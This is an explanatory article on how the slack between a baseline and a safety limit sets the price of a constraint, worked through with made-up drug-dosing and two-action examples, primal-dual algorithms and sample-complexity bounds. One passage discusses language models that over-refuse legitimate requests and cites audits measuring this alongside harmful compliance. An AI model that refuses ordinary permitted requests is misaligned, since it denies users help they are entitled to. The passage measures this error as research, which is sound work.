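# How the margin between typical behavior and a safety limit determines the cost of staying safe

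## Safety limits, slack and the kinds of cost

A safety limit is the highest level of harm or other unwanted effects that someone will accept while pursuing another goal. Doctors who test a drug accept side effects up to a certain rate. A company that sends notifications through an app accepts that a few customers will tire of them and opt out. Developers of AI systems want a model to answer as many requests as possible while almost never helping with harmful ones. Staying within these limits means giving up some benefit to patients, some customer engagement or some useful answers. Researchers who study learning under constraints have worked out in some detail how the size of this loss depends on the room between current behavior and the limit.

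### A drug with a cap on side effects

The basic problem fits on one line:

maximize r(x) subject to c(x) ≤ τ

Here x is a behavior, meaning anything the decision-maker can choose, such as a dose, a rule for assigning doses or a robot's whole policy. Its expected reward is r(x), its expected cost is c(x), and the safety limit is τ.

Phase I trials, the first tests of a drug in people, usually have a target probability of a toxic reaction between 0.2 and 0.35 and three to ten doses to choose from, according to *On Multi-Armed Bandit Designs for Dose-Finding Clinical Trials* (2019). Traditional trials look only for the dose whose toxicity is closest to that target. In *Learning for Dose Allocation in Adaptive Clinical Trials with Safety Constraints*, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2020) instead try to help as many trial patients as possible while keeping toxicity under the threshold, which is the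 problem described above.

Suppose a made-up drug has three doses and a safety limit of τ = 0.30, meaning a dose may harm at most 30 patients in 100. The low dose harms 5 patients in 100 and helps 10. The standard dose harms 28 and helps 40. The strong dose harms 48 and helps 60, so it breaks the limit. Doctors already use the standard dose and know it is safe, so it is the baseline, with cost c0 = 0.28 and reward r0 = 0.40.

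Slack, τ − c(x), is how far a behavior x stays below the limit. The standard dose has a slack of 0.02 and the low dose 0.25. A behavior is strictly feasible if it has positive slack for every limit, and Slater's condition requires at least one such behavior to exist. Both doses are strictly feasible, so the drug example satisfies the condition.

If doctors may assign doses by lottery, they can improve on the baseline. The best lottery over the three doses gives one patient in ten the strong dose and the rest the standard one. Its expected cost is 0.9 × 0.28 + 0.1 × 0.48 = 0.30, which is exactly the limit, and its expected reward is 0.42. Raising the limit by 0.01, to 0.31, would let doctors give the strong dose to 15 percent of patients, which would also raise the expected reward by 0.01, to 0.43.

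This exchange rate is the multiplier, λ. In *Convex Optimization*, Boyd and Vandenberghe derive it as the slope of the best achievable value as the limit moves. With the right λ, the decision-maker can drop the limit as a separate constraint and maximize r(x) − λ(c(x) − τ), which subtracts λ for each unit of harm above τ and adds λ for each unit of slack. At λ = 1 the low dose scores 0.35, while the standard and strong doses both score 0.42, the same value that the best lottery reached. This tie is why a mixture of the two is optimal. At λ = 0.5 the strong dose would score highest and break the limit, while at λ = 1.2 the standard dose would score highest and leave its slack unused.

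For convex problems, Slater's condition guarantees that a finite price of this kind exists. (A problem is convex, roughly, when blending two behaviors never does worse than the average of their results.) Fully linear problems, like the lottery over doses, have such a price even without slack. But a finite price can still be very high when there is little slack.

Slater's condition dates from 1950. The original paper, reprinted as *Lagrange Multipliers Revisited* (Slater, 2014), took up Harold Kuhn and Albert Tucker's method of turning constrained maximum problems into saddle-point problems, where one side picks the behavior and the other picks the penalty for violating the constraints. Optimization researchers later assumed the condition in standard analyses of their algorithms, according to *Online Primal-Dual Mirror Descent under Stochastic Constraints* (2019), and in the 2010s it spread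 to online learning, where a learner makes a series of decisions and sees the result of each only afterwards. Yu, Lee and Lee (2026), in *Constrained Online Convex Optimization without Slater's Condition*, point to a 2017 algorithm whose bound on total violations is inversely proportional to the slack the condition supplies.

### Three margins

"The margin to the limit" can mean at least three different things, and the literature has results about each.

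The starting margin, d = τ − c0, is the slack of the known baseline, which is the slack the decision-maker has on the first day. *Contextual Bandits with Stage-wise Constraints* (Pacchiano, Ghavamzadeh and Bartlett, 2024) calls it the safety gap.

The Slater margin, ρ, is the largest slack that any available behavior can achieve on all limits at once. When there are several limits, each behavior is rated by its smallest slack, and ρ is the highest such rating. For example, a dose with a slack of 0.10 on nausea and 0.01 on liver damage is rated 0.01. Some papers write ρ as ζ and call it the Slater constant.

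Δ is the slack between the safety limit and the best safe behavior, which is the most rewarding thing the decision-maker can do within the limit.

The table gives all three for four imaginary drugs with τ = 0.30. Drug A is the one above.

| Drug | Cost of baseline (c0) | Lowest available cost | Cost of best safe behavior | d | ρ | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.28 | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.25 | 0 |
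| B | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0 |
| C | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0 |
| D | 0.28 | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.02 | 0.25 | 0.18 |

Drug B differs from drug A only in its baseline. Doctors have been using a cautious dose, so they have ten times as much room to experiment. Every available dose of drug C is close to the limit, so searching won't find one with a comfortable margin. The benefit of drug D stops increasing at a low dose, a pattern that Shen and colleagues describe for some targeted cancer drugs, and the best choice is the lowest dose that reaches the plateau. The multiplier for drug D is zero because a looser limit would add no benefit.

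Neither d nor Δ can exceed ρ, because the baseline and the best safe behavior are both among the available behaviors. Otherwise the three can vary independently. These values also depend on which behaviors count as available. For example, if doctors may withhold the drug, and withholding it causes no harm, then ρ equals τ.

A learner usually knows d but not ρ. In *Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints* (Zuo and Stradi, 2026), the learner starts with a baseline and an upper bound on its cost, and d is the distance from that bound to the limit. Poor knowledge of the baseline's cost therefore shrinks the starting margin too. If the doctors could only establish that the standard dose harms at most 29 patients in 100, they would have to use d = 0.01, even though the true slack is 0.02.

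The gap Δ matters because a learner that has to be sure of staying safe can use only behaviors that look safe under every plausible estimate of their cost. If the best behavior lies well inside the limit, enough data will eventually show that it is safe, but if it lies exactly on the limit, some plausible estimate will nearly always put it over. *Linear Stochastic Bandits Under Safety Constraints* (Amani, Alizadeh and Thrampoulidis, 2019) proves a better guarantee for its algorithm when Δ is positive and known than when Δ is zero. A large starting margin doesn't make up for a Δ of zero, so drug B still has this problem despite its starting margin of 0.20.

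### What it means to stay within the limit

The lottery for drug A meets the limit on average over the draw, but one patient in ten receives a dose with a 48 percent risk of harm. Whether that is acceptable depends on how the limit is interpreted, and several interpretations are in use.

Under the strictest reading, the limit applies to every action. This rules out the lottery, so the best safe behavior for drug A becomes the standard dose, the achievable reward drops from 0.42 to 0.40, and Δ rises from 0 to 0.02. Under a milder reading, the limit in each round applies only to the expected cost of the rule that picks the action, which allows the lottery. Pacchiano and colleagues analyze both, and say they study the milder kind because limits on every action are often quite restrictive.

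A limit on the total or average over the whole run is milder still. Suppose the limit is an average toxicity of 0.30, and 100 patients receive doses with a toxicity of 0.40 before the next 100 receive doses with a toxicity of 0.20. The average is 0.30, so the limit holds. But each dose in the first half was 0.10 too toxic, which adds up to ten expected cases of harm above the permitted level. Yu and colleagues therefore keep two violation totals. The ordinary total lets later slack cancel earlier excess, so it would be zero here. The "hard" total counts only the excess, so it would be ten.

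Real designs can combine these ideas. Shen and colleagues require the average toxicity over the trial to stay under the threshold with high probability, and their algorithm begins by giving each dose, including the unsafe ones, to one patient. They also prove a separate bound on the number of patients who get an unsafe dose, and this bound does not grow with the size of the trial. That may be a good tradeoff, but it does not guarantee that every dose stays within the limit.

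A second distinction is how strictly the limit must hold. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained MDPs* (Vaswani, Yang and Szepesvári, 2022) defines two versions of the task for a learner that must return one good behavior at the end. Both require a reward within a small error ε of the best. The relaxed version also allows the cost to exceed the limit by up to ε, while the strict version allows no violation. For drug A with ε = 0.01, a rule with a reward of 0.41 and a cost of 0.31 meets the relaxed requirement but not the strict one.

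This difference changes what the learner has to do. The learner estimates costs from noisy data, so if it aims exactly at 0.30, it will sometimes land above it. To meet a strict requirement, it aims lower, say at 0.29, so that errors in its estimates do not cause a violation. This tightening uses up slack. Drug A has plenty of slack, but with drug C, a learner whose estimates are uncertain by 0.04 would have to aim at 0.26, and no dose meets that target.

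Even a strict guarantee usually allows a small probability of failure, because a learner's data can always be unrepresentative by chance. "Zero violation" in this literature generally means zero violation with high probability.

### What staying safe costs

The simplest cost is the reward lost on each decision. Without a limit, doctors who cared only about benefit would give everyone the strong dose and help 60 patients in 100. The limit reduces that to 42. If the learner tightens the limit by one hundredth, to 0.29, the number drops to 41, because the share of patients helped falls by as much as the limit does. The loss recurs with every patient while the limit or the tightening stays in place.

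Another kind of cost is the number of samples a learner needs to identify a behavior that is both good enough and safe enough. A sample is one observation, such as one patient's response in a trial or one run of a simulator. Vaswani and colleagues count simulator queries. Under a strict requirement, the number needed in the worst case grows as 1/ρ², so halving the Slater margin ρ quadruples it.

Regret measures what a learner loses while it is still learning. It is the total reward lost compared with always using the best safe behavior:

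regret over T rounds = Σ [r(x*) − r(x_t)], summed over t = 1, …, T

where x* is the best safe behavior and x_t is what the learner did in round t. Doctors who stay with the baseline of drug A lose 0.02 per patient, or 20 successful treatments over 1,000 patients. Regret leaves out the 18 patients in 100 whom the limit itself costs, because the comparison is with the best safe behavior and not with the best behavior overall. A low regret therefore does not mean that the limit was cheap.

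Researchers mostly care about how regret grows with T. If it grows in proportion to T, the learner never improves. If it grows like √T, a learner that has lost 100 units after 10,000 rounds will have lost 1,000 after a million, so its average loss per round will have fallen from 0.01 to 0.001. When the limit must hold in every round, the known bounds multiply terms like √T by 1/d or 1/ρ, so a thin margin can greatly increase regret during the learning period.

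For language models, the cost that users notice is over-refusal, which means declining a legitimate request. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the example "How to kill a python process", an ordinary programming question that superficially resembles a violent one. Harmful compliance is the opposite error, fulfilling a request that the model should have declined. In *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) measure over-refusal as a share of benign prompts and harmful compliance as a share of toxic ones.

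The separate denominators are important because two models can refuse the same number of requests and have very different error rates. If two models each receive 1,000 legitimate requests and 200 harmful ones, each might refuse 248 and fulfill the rest. One refuses 50 legitimate requests and 198 harmful ones, so its over-refusal rate is 5 percent and its harmful compliance rate is 1 percent. The other refuses 148 legitimate requests and 100 harmful ones, so its rates are 14.8 and 50 percent. Al Hasan and Biswas found almost no correlation between the two rates across the 21 models they audited.

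This maps only partly onto the drug trial, with harmful compliance as the cost under the limit and answers to legitimate requests as the reward. The theorems assume a numerical limit and a cost that the learner can estimate, while a deployed model may refuse for reasons that involve no such calculation. The starting point also differs, since a baseline is safe by definition. For a language model, typical behavior means the outputs of the reference model, the version before safety training, which may well be over the limit from the start.

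## Why the price of a limit rises as slack shrinks

For drug A the multiplier λ was 1, so each extra hundredth of permitted toxicity added a hundredth of benefit. In other problems the multiplier can be 25 or 1,000, and in some no finite multiplier exists. A short proof gives an upper bound on the multiplier that depends on the slack.

### The price as a slope

Let v(τ) be the highest expected reward available under the limit τ:

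v(τ) = max r(x) subject to c(x) ≤ τ

For drug A, with doses assigned by lottery, the graph of v consists of straight pieces. It starts at v(0.05) = 0.10, because only the low dose fits under that limit. It climbs with a slope of about 1.3 to 0.40 at τ = 0.28, then with a slope of 1 to 0.60 at τ = 0.48. After that it is flat, because the strong dose is already allowed and no other dose does better. Doctors use the first bit of permitted harm where it brings the most benefit, so the slope falls from each piece to the next as the limit loosens, which makes v concave.

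The penalized objective from the drug example has a name, the Lagrangian:

L(x, λ) = r(x) − λ(c(x) − τ)

Suppose λ is the right price, meaning that the highest value of L over all behaviors equals v(τ). Now take any other limit τ′ and any behavior x that meets it. Then

v(τ) ≥ r(x) − λ(c(x) − τ) ≥ r(x) − λ(τ′ − τ)

The left inequality holds because no behavior scores above v(τ) at this price, and the right one because c(x) ≤ τ′. The best behavior under τ′ has reward v(τ′), so v(τ′) ≤ v(τ) + λ(τ′ − τ).

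In other words, a straight line with slope λ through the point (τ, v(τ)) never goes below the graph of v. Where the graph is smooth, only the tangent has this property, so λ is the slope of v. At a corner, many lines have it, and any slope between the graph's slopes just to the left and right of the corner is a valid price. The textbook appendix *Lagrangian Methods for Constrained Optimization* describes the same picture for problems with several limits, where a tangent plane replaces the line.

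### A ceiling on the price

Let x̄ be any strictly feasible behavior, and let s = τ − c(x̄) be its slack. Since v(τ) is the highest value of the Lagrangian, it is at least the value at x̄:

v(τ) ≥ r(x̄) + λs

Rearranging gives the bound:

λ ≤ (v(τ) − r(x̄)) / s

So the price is at most the difference in reward between the best safe behavior and x̄, divided by x̄'s slack s. At price λ, x̄ receives a bonus of λs for its slack. If λ were above the bound, x̄'s reward plus this bonus would exceed the reward of the best safe behavior, which cannot happen at the right price. *Convergence and Sample Complexity of Natural Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) proves the bound this way for reinforcement learning.

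Every strictly feasible behavior gives a ceiling on the price, and the lowest ceiling is the most informative. For drug A, the low dose gives (0.42 − 0.10) / 0.25 = 1.28. The standard dose gives (0.42 − 0.40) / 0.02 = 1, which is the true price. The standard dose has less than a tenth of the low dose's slack but gives a better ceiling because it gives up only 0.02 of benefit, compared with 0.32 for the low dose.

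Researchers rarely know these rewards in advance. If all rewards lie between 0 and 1, the numerator is at most 1, and the behavior with the most slack gives λ ≤ 1/ρ, where ρ is the Slater margin. When rewards add up over a task with H steps, the bound becomes H/ρ. *Last-Iterate Guarantees for Online Reinforcement Learning in Structured Constrained MDPs* (2026) uses this form. Ding and colleagues call Slater's condition mild in practice because people usually know some policy that meets the limit with slack left over. That is fair if the aim is only to show that a price exists, but a margin of 0.001 also satisfies the condition, and the first bound then guarantees only that the price is at most 1,000.

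With several limits, each limit i has its own price λᵢ, and x̄ has a slack sᵢ on each. The same argument gives

λ₁s₁ + λ₂s₂ + … ≤ v(τ) − r(x̄)

*Primal subgradient methods with predefined stepsizes* (Nesterov, 2023) uses this form. Many papers simplify it by replacing every slack with the smallest one. For example, *A Primal-Dual Algorithm for Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Linear MDPs* (2024) bounds the sum of the prices by 1/ρ, and *On distributed convex optimization under inequality and equality constraints* (Zhu and Martínez, 2010) bounds the length of the vector of prices by the reward gap divided by the smallest slack.

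The simplified inequality is weaker than the full one. Suppose the dose with a slack of 0.10 on nausea and 0.01 on liver damage helps 20 fewer patients in 100 than the best safe choice. The full inequality caps the price of the nausea limit at 2 and the price of the liver limit at 20. The simplified version only caps the sum of the two prices at 20, which would allow a nausea price of 20. So little slack on one limit doesn't necessarily mean high prices for the others.

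### Two actions and a thin margin

Prices do reach the ceiling in a very simple problem. Suppose the limit is 0.5 and there are two actions. The valuable action has a reward of 1 and a cost of 0.5. The safe action has a reward of 0.5 and a lower cost, c0. The safe action is both the baseline and the least costly behavior available, so the starting margin d and the Slater margin ρ are both 0.5 − c0.

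With the limit at 0.5, the decision-maker can always take the valuable action and lose nothing. Now suppose the decision-maker tightens the limit to 0.48, perhaps because the cost estimates could be off by 0.02. The valuable action alone is now too costly, so the decision-maker has to mix in the safe one. Switching a share q of the rounds to the safe action lowers the expected cost by q(0.5 − c0). To lower it by 0.02, the share has to be 0.02 / (0.5 − c0). Each of those rounds gives up a reward of 0.5, so the average loss is

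0.5 × 0.02 / (0.5 − c0)

| Cost of safe action (c0) | Slack (d) | Share of rounds on safe action | Reward lost per round | Price (λ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.20 | 10% | 0.05 | 2.5 |
| 0.40 | 0.10 | 20% | 0.10 | 5 |
| 0.46 | 0.04 | 50% | 0.25 | 12.5 |
| 0.48 | 0.02 | 100% | 0.50 | 25 |

The limit tightens by 0.02 in every row, but how much each safe round lowers the average varies by row. When the safe action is only slightly safer than the valuable one, lowering the average by 0.02 takes many safe rounds. If the safe action has a cost of 0.48, every round must be safe, and no behavior would satisfy a tighter limit.

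The price in the last column, 0.5/d, equals the ceiling because the safe action gives up a reward of 0.5 and has a slack of d. The graph of v has a corner at τ = 0.5, because raising the limit further does not increase v. Any price between 0 and 0.5/d is valid at that point, but the highest, 0.5/d, applies to a decision-maker who has to tighten the limit.

All this assumes the limit applies to the expected cost of a mixture of actions. If it applies to every action, the tightened limit rules out the valuable action completely, and the loss is 0.5 per round in every row of the table. Extra slack in the baseline therefore helps only if the decision-maker can mix actions.

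### When the safe option shrinks toward the best one

In the two-action example, the safe action stays 0.5 worse than the valuable one no matter how small the slack gets. In many problems, this difference shrinks along with the slack, so the price rises more slowly.

If the reward is x and x² cannot exceed a limit b, the highest achievable reward is √b. The price of the limit is the slope of √b with respect to b, which is 1/(2√b). At b = 0.25 the price is 1, at b = 0.01 it is 5, and at b = 0.0001 it is 50. The point x = 0 has the most slack, b. When this slack shrinks by a factor of 100, the price rises by a factor of only 10, because the reward lost by choosing x = 0 instead of √b also shrinks by a factor of 10.

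The ceiling computed from x = 0 is √b / b = 1/√b, twice the true price. A strictly feasible point closer to the limit gives a tighter ceiling. At x = 0.9√b, the ceiling is about 0.53/√b, and it approaches the true price as x approaches √b.

At b = 0, no finite price can enforce the limit. Only x = 0 meets it, so the best achievable reward is 0 and no behavior has any slack. At any finite price λ, the penalized objective x − λx² peaks at x = 1/(2λ), where it equals 1/(4λ). That is more than the 0 obtained at x = 0, so some violation is always worthwhile, although a higher price makes it smaller.

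In Nesterov's two-dimensional example of the same problem, the task is to find the lowest point with a horizontal coordinate of at least 1 in a disc of radius 1 centered at the origin. Only the rightmost point of the disc qualifies, and its height is 0. Loosening the requirement by ε lowers the minimum height to −√(ε(2 − ε)). For ε = 0.0001, the height drops by about 0.014, or 141 times the change in the limit, and this ratio keeps growing as ε shrinks. The graph of the minimum height against ε is vertical at ε = 0, so it has no finite slope that could serve as a price.

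### When the price stays low

Thin slack doesn't always mean a high price. Change one number in the two-action example, so that the valuable action costs 1 instead of 0.5. The limit is still 0.5, and the safe action still has reward r0 and cost c0. The best policy now mixes the two actions even before any tightening. Moving all the way from the safe action to the valuable one gains 1 − r0 in reward and adds 1 − c0 in cost, so the price is

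λ = (1 − r0) / (1 − c0)

With r0 = 0.5, the price is 0.71 when the slack is 0.20 and 0.96 when the slack is 0.02. It never rises above 1, however close the safe action is to the limit. Tightening the limit by 0.02 loses about 0.014 when the slack is 0.20 and 0.019 when it is 0.02. The corresponding losses were 0.05 and 0.50 when the valuable action sat exactly at the limit.

The proof of the ceiling explains the difference through its numerator, v(τ) − r(x̄), which is the gap between the best safe behavior and the safe alternative. When the valuable action costs 1 and slack is small, the best mixture can include only a little of that action, so it is barely better than the safe action. The gap shrinks in proportion to the slack, and the ratio stays bounded. In the problem with x² ≤ b, the gap shrinks like the square root of the slack, so the price grows like one over the square root of the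 slack. In the original example, the gap doesn't shrink, so the price grows like one over the slack.

In many problems, the price is therefore far below the general bound of 1/ρ. It approaches the bound when something valuable is right at the limit and the safe alternative is much worse. A good safe alternative keeps the price low even when slack is small. If the safe action in the original example had a reward of 0.99, a slack of 0.02 would give a price of only 0.5.

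A low price also doesn't mean that the limit takes away little reward, because the price, given by the multiplier, measures only the effect of a small change in the limit. When the valuable action costs 1 and the slack is 0.02, the best policy earns about 0.52, compared with 1 without a limit. The limit takes away almost half the reward, but tightening it takes away hardly any more. When the valuable action costs 0.5, the limit takes away nothing, but tightening it by 0.02 takes away half the reward.

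### Why reinforcement learning has a price too

The proof of the ceiling started from a price at which the maximum of the Lagrangian equals v(τ). Some problems have no such price. The maximum may exceed v(τ) at every price, and mathematicians call the smallest excess the duality gap. Lotteries over doses have no gap, because a lottery averages the costs and rewards of the doses it mixes.

In reinforcement learning, a system learns a policy, a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state, by trying actions and observing rewards. With limits on expected cost, the problem is a constrained Markov decision process, or constrained MDP. This case is less straightforward because averaging two policies state by state does not average their results.

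Suppose a robot in a corridor has to move right twice to reach a goal. A policy that always moves right reaches the goal every time, and one that never moves right never reaches it. A policy that moves right with probability 0.5 in both places succeeds only a quarter of the time, rather than half, the average of the other two. Ding and colleagues construct a constrained MDP in which the expected reward is not a concave function of the policy's parameters and the set of parameters that meet the limit is not convex.

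Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019) proved in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* that constrained reinforcement learning has no duality gap if rewards are bounded and Slater's condition holds. They showed that v is still concave, which together with Slater's condition rules out a gap.

A policy can be described by how often it visits each state and takes each action there, with later visits counting for less. Expected reward and expected cost are both linear in these frequencies. For any two policies, there is always a third whose frequencies are the average of theirs. In the corridor, this third policy moves right with probability 0.5 at the start and with probability 1 in the second place. It reaches the goal half the time, as if the robot had flipped a coin at the start to choose between the two policies. The best reward under an intermediate limit is therefore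 at least the corresponding average of the best rewards under a tighter and a looser limit.

*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021) concludes that, apart from finding the right multipliers, constrained reinforcement learning is no harder than ordinary reinforcement learning.

The result covers policies that can assign any probabilities at all. Real systems use neural networks or other functions with a limited number of parameters, which can only approximate some policies. Paternain and colleagues show that the resulting loss is at most proportional to

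(B₀ + ‖λ‖₁B) × ε / (1 − γ)

Here ε is the approximation error, B₀ and B are bounds on the reward and on the constraint signals, and γ is the discount factor, which sets how much later rewards count. ‖λ‖₁ is the sum of the multipliers for a slightly tightened version of the problem. A high price therefore magnifies approximation errors. If B₀ = B = 1 and ε / (1 − γ) = 0.01, raising the price from 2.5 to 25 raises the expression from 0.035 to 0.26. If the tightened problem has no solution, the multiplier is infinite and nothing is guaranteed.

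Paternain and colleagues also ran a small test in which an agent had to cross a grid to a goal. The shortest route used an unsafe bridge, and the limit required the agent to avoid that bridge with 99 percent probability. The duality gap was effectively zero when the algorithm found the best policy exactly at each price. The gap grew when they forced the agent to treat groups of neighboring squares alike, and with the coarsest grouping the agent could not learn a successful policy.

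The zero-gap result also needs a single, fixed environment. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) studies policies that have to perform well in the worst case over a range of possible environments, and gives an example with a positive gap that disappears when the range shrinks to one environment. A designer who wants protection against an uncertain environment therefore can't assume there is a price that reproduces the limit.

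### Why a high price slows the search for it

Nobody hands a learner the right multiplier. Primal-dual algorithms look for it while they improve the policy, and developers use versions of them when training language models under a harm limit. At each update the algorithm improves the policy's penalized reward at the current price, then adjusts the price:

new λ = old λ + η × (cost of the policy − τ)

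The price rises when the policy is over the limit and falls when the policy is under it, but never below zero. The step size η sets how fast the price changes.

In the two-action example, a higher right price keeps the algorithm above its target for longer. Suppose the valuable action again costs 0.5, the algorithm aims for the tightened limit of 0.48, and λ starts at 0 with η = 0.1. As long as the price is below 0.5/d, the valuable action has the higher penalized reward, so the algorithm takes it and overshoots the target by 0.02. Each such update raises the price by only 0.002. With a slack of 0.20, the algorithm needs 1,250 updates to reach the right price of 2.5. With a slack of 0.04, it needs 6,250 updates to reach 12.5.

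After that, the price hovers around the right value and the algorithm switches back and forth between the safe action and the valuable one. With a slack of 0.20, one safe round lowers the price by 0.018 and nine valuable rounds raise it again, which gives the 10 percent share of safe rounds in the table. The average meets the target, but no single round uses the mixture the decision-maker wants. Knowing the right price doesn't solve this, because the two actions score equally at that price. *Last-Iterate Guarantees for Online Reinforcement Learning in Structured Constrained MDPs* also warns against treating a constrained problem as an ordinary one with a fixed weighted reward, because the algorithm has to adjust the price to reach the right tradeoff.

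A larger step size would get to the right price sooner, but then the price would swing more widely around it. Simonetto and Jamali-Rad (2015), in *Primal Recovery from Consensus-Based Dual Decomposition for Distributed Convex Optimization*, state the tradeoff for convex problems. After k updates, the excess over the best objective value is at most

Λ² / (2ηk) + ηG² / 2

where Λ is a bound on the multipliers and G² stands for a constant that depends on how far behaviors can be from the limit. To push the second part below a target error, η has to be small. The first part then forces k to grow in proportion to Λ². If Λ is proportional to one over the slack, halving the slack quadruples the number of updates that this bound calls for.

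The square arises because such proofs measure progress by the squared distance between the current price and the right one. Apart from a small error due to the step size η, each update reduces this squared distance by at least 2ηε while the price is still off by enough to matter, where ε is the target accuracy. An algorithm that starts from zero has a squared distance of λ² to cover, so it needs at most λ² / (2ηε) updates. Paternain and colleagues prove a bound of this form for reinforcement learning. The bound covers the worst case, and actual runs can be faster. In the two-action example, a price five times as high took five times as many updates, rather than the 25 times that the bound allows.

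Most analyses also confine the price to a fixed range, which has to contain the right price. If a designer capped the price at 5 when the right one was 12.5, the algorithm in the example would take the valuable action forever and never meet its target. Ding and colleagues let the price go up to 2/((1 − γ)ρ), which is twice the ceiling from the proof. They do this because, at exactly the right price, a policy that breaks the limit can score as well as one that keeps it, so a good score doesn't rule out violations. A penalty at least twice as high prevents such ties.

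In *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* (Lu, Lin and colleagues, 2026), the algorithm searches for each limit's price within a range proportional to one over the slack that a known policy has on that limit. The paper describes this slack as the width of the region of permitted policies and as a measure of the problem's difficulty. In the basic analysis, the algorithm only approximates the best policy at each price, and the size of the search range multiplies the resulting errors. A designer who uses a very low estimate of the slack to be cautious therefore widens the range and weakens the guarantee.

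In the bounds that Ding and colleagues prove, thin slack weakens the guarantee on safety during training but doesn't affect the guarantee on reward. After T updates, the average shortfall in reward is at most 7 / ((1 − γ)²√T), which doesn't depend on the slack ρ. The average violation is at most (2/ρ + 4ρ) / ((1 − γ)²√T). When ρ falls from 0.20 to 0.02, the factor 2/ρ + 4ρ rises from 10.8 to about 100. Because the bound shrinks in proportion to 1/√T, the algorithm then needs about 86 times as many updates to guarantee the same maximum average violation.

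These guarantees concern averages over all the policies the algorithm went through. To use them directly, an operator would have to store every policy and draw one at random, and Lu and colleagues point out that the one drawn may badly violate the limit. Their method returns a single final policy instead. It adds a small bonus for randomness, so that the best policy at each price is unique and changes gradually as the price moves. This removes the back-and-forth but requires more computation. If the algorithm improves the policy once per price change, the number of updates needed for an error of ε grows like 1/ε^3.5, so halving the error takes about 11 times as many. If it instead solves for the policy almost completely before each price change, the number grows like 1/ε², so halving the error takes about four times as many. Both rates assume the algorithm can compute the expected cost of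 each policy exactly.

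## How uncertainty about the limit turns into lost reward

In the two-action example, tightening the limit by 0.02 reduced the reward per round by 0.05 when the slack was 0.20, and by 0.50 when the slack was 0.02. The amount of tightening was fixed in that example, but in practice it depends on how accurately the learner can estimate the costs, which depends on how much data it has.

### From a noisy estimate to a lost reward

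Suppose the cost in that example is the probability of harm. The learner knows the safe action's cost from long experience but not the valuable action's, so it tries the valuable action N times in a simulator and counts how often harm occurs. The valuable action's true cost is 0.5, equal to the limit.

After N trials, the estimate is within about 1/√N of the truth 95 percent of the time. With 2,500 trials, this margin of error is 0.02. An estimate of 0.50 could then mean a true cost of 0.52, so a learner under a strict requirement aims for 0.48 and mixes in enough safe rounds to get there. It pays for this tightening at the price λ, which is 0.5/d in this example. If e is the margin of error, the loss per round is

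λ × e = 0.5e / d

To lose at most ε = 0.05 per round, the learner needs a margin of error of at most 0.1d.

| Slack (d) | Price (λ) | Permitted error | Trials needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 2.5 | 0.02 | 2,500 |
| 0.10 | 5 | 0.01 | 10,000 |
| 0.04 | 12.5 | 0.004 | 62,500 |
| 0.02 | 25 | 0.002 | 250,000 |

With a tenth of the slack, the learner needs an estimate ten times as precise. That takes 100 times as many trials, because the error after N trials shrinks in proportion to 1/√N. The same reasoning works for any problem with rewards between 0 and 1. If the slack is ρ, each unit of error reduces the reward by at most 1/ρ, so an error of ερ reduces it by at most ε. Getting the error that small takes about 1/(ε²ρ²) samples.

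The figures in the table are for an estimate of exactly 0.50. If the estimate is 0.52 and the learner aims for 0.48, it adds enough safe rounds to cut the cost by 0.04, and the loss nearly doubles. To keep the loss within 0.05 even then, the learner has to halve its margin of error. That takes four times as many trials, or 10,000 with a slack of 0.20 and a million with a slack of 0.02.

A relaxed requirement that allows a violation of 0.05 is much easier to meet. The learner can loosen its target to 0.525 and needs a margin of error of only 0.025. The valuable action then passes even if the learner overestimates its cost by the full margin, and no action that passes has a true cost above 0.55. This takes 1,600 trials at any slack. The strict requirement takes about 6 times as many with a slack of 0.20 and 625 times as many with a slack of 0.02. These ratios are the squares of the prices,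 2.5 and 25.

### A simulator for problems with many states

The two-action example repeats a single decision, but in a constrained MDP each action also affects the next state. At each step, the system is in one of S states and the learner picks one of A actions. The learner receives a reward and incurs a cost, both between 0 and 1, and the system moves to a next state with probabilities that depend on the current state and the action.

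With a discount factor of γ, the total reward and the total cost are each at most 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 for γ = 0.9 and 100 for γ = 0.99. This is also roughly the number of future steps that matter. The limit τ, the Slater margin ρ and the permitted loss ε are in the same units as the totals.

Vaswani and colleagues asked how many samples a learner needs in such a problem if it has a generative model, which is a simulator that returns a random next state for any state and action the learner chooses. The learner can test an action in a state without first reaching that state, and dangerous actions do no harm in the simulator. Exploration is therefore not an issue, and only the amount of data matters. The analysis treats rewards and costs as known and the transition probabilities as unknown, because the probabilities are harder to learn.

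The algorithm queries the simulator N times for every state-action pair and estimates each transition probability as the share of those queries that led to that next state. It then replaces the limit τ with a slightly different limit τ′ and solves the estimated problem with a primal-dual method, which searches for the right Lagrange multiplier on the safety constraint. It outputs a policy drawn at random from all those found during the search.

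To make their proof work, Vaswani and colleagues add a tiny random amount to each reward, which breaks ties between actions, and round the constraint's Lagrange multiplier to a fine grid. The algorithm evaluates its policies on the same data it used to compute them, so ordinary error bounds don't apply directly. With no ties and a finite list of multipliers, they could bound the error for every policy the algorithm might produce.

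The price search runs entirely on the estimated copy, so it needs no further samples, but it does take computing time. Under the strict requirement, the number of price updates in the proof grows as 1/ρ⁴, so halving the slack ρ multiplies that number by 16.

### What it costs to allow no violation

Under the relaxed requirement, the algorithm loosens the limit by 3ε/8. The best policy then still looks acceptable in the estimated copy, as long as its estimated cost is off by no more than 3ε/8. The policy that the algorithm returns may exceed the true limit by the 3ε/8 of loosening, another 3ε/8 of estimation error and ε/4 from stopping the price search early, which add up to ε. The total number of samples, leaving out constants and logarithms here and below, is

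SA / ((1 − γ)³ε²)

Vaswani and colleagues conclude that when small violations are acceptable, learning under a safety limit is as easy as learning without one, since both need the same number of samples in the worst case. The Slater margin doesn't appear in the formula for this number, because loosening the limit creates some slack even where the original problem has hardly any.

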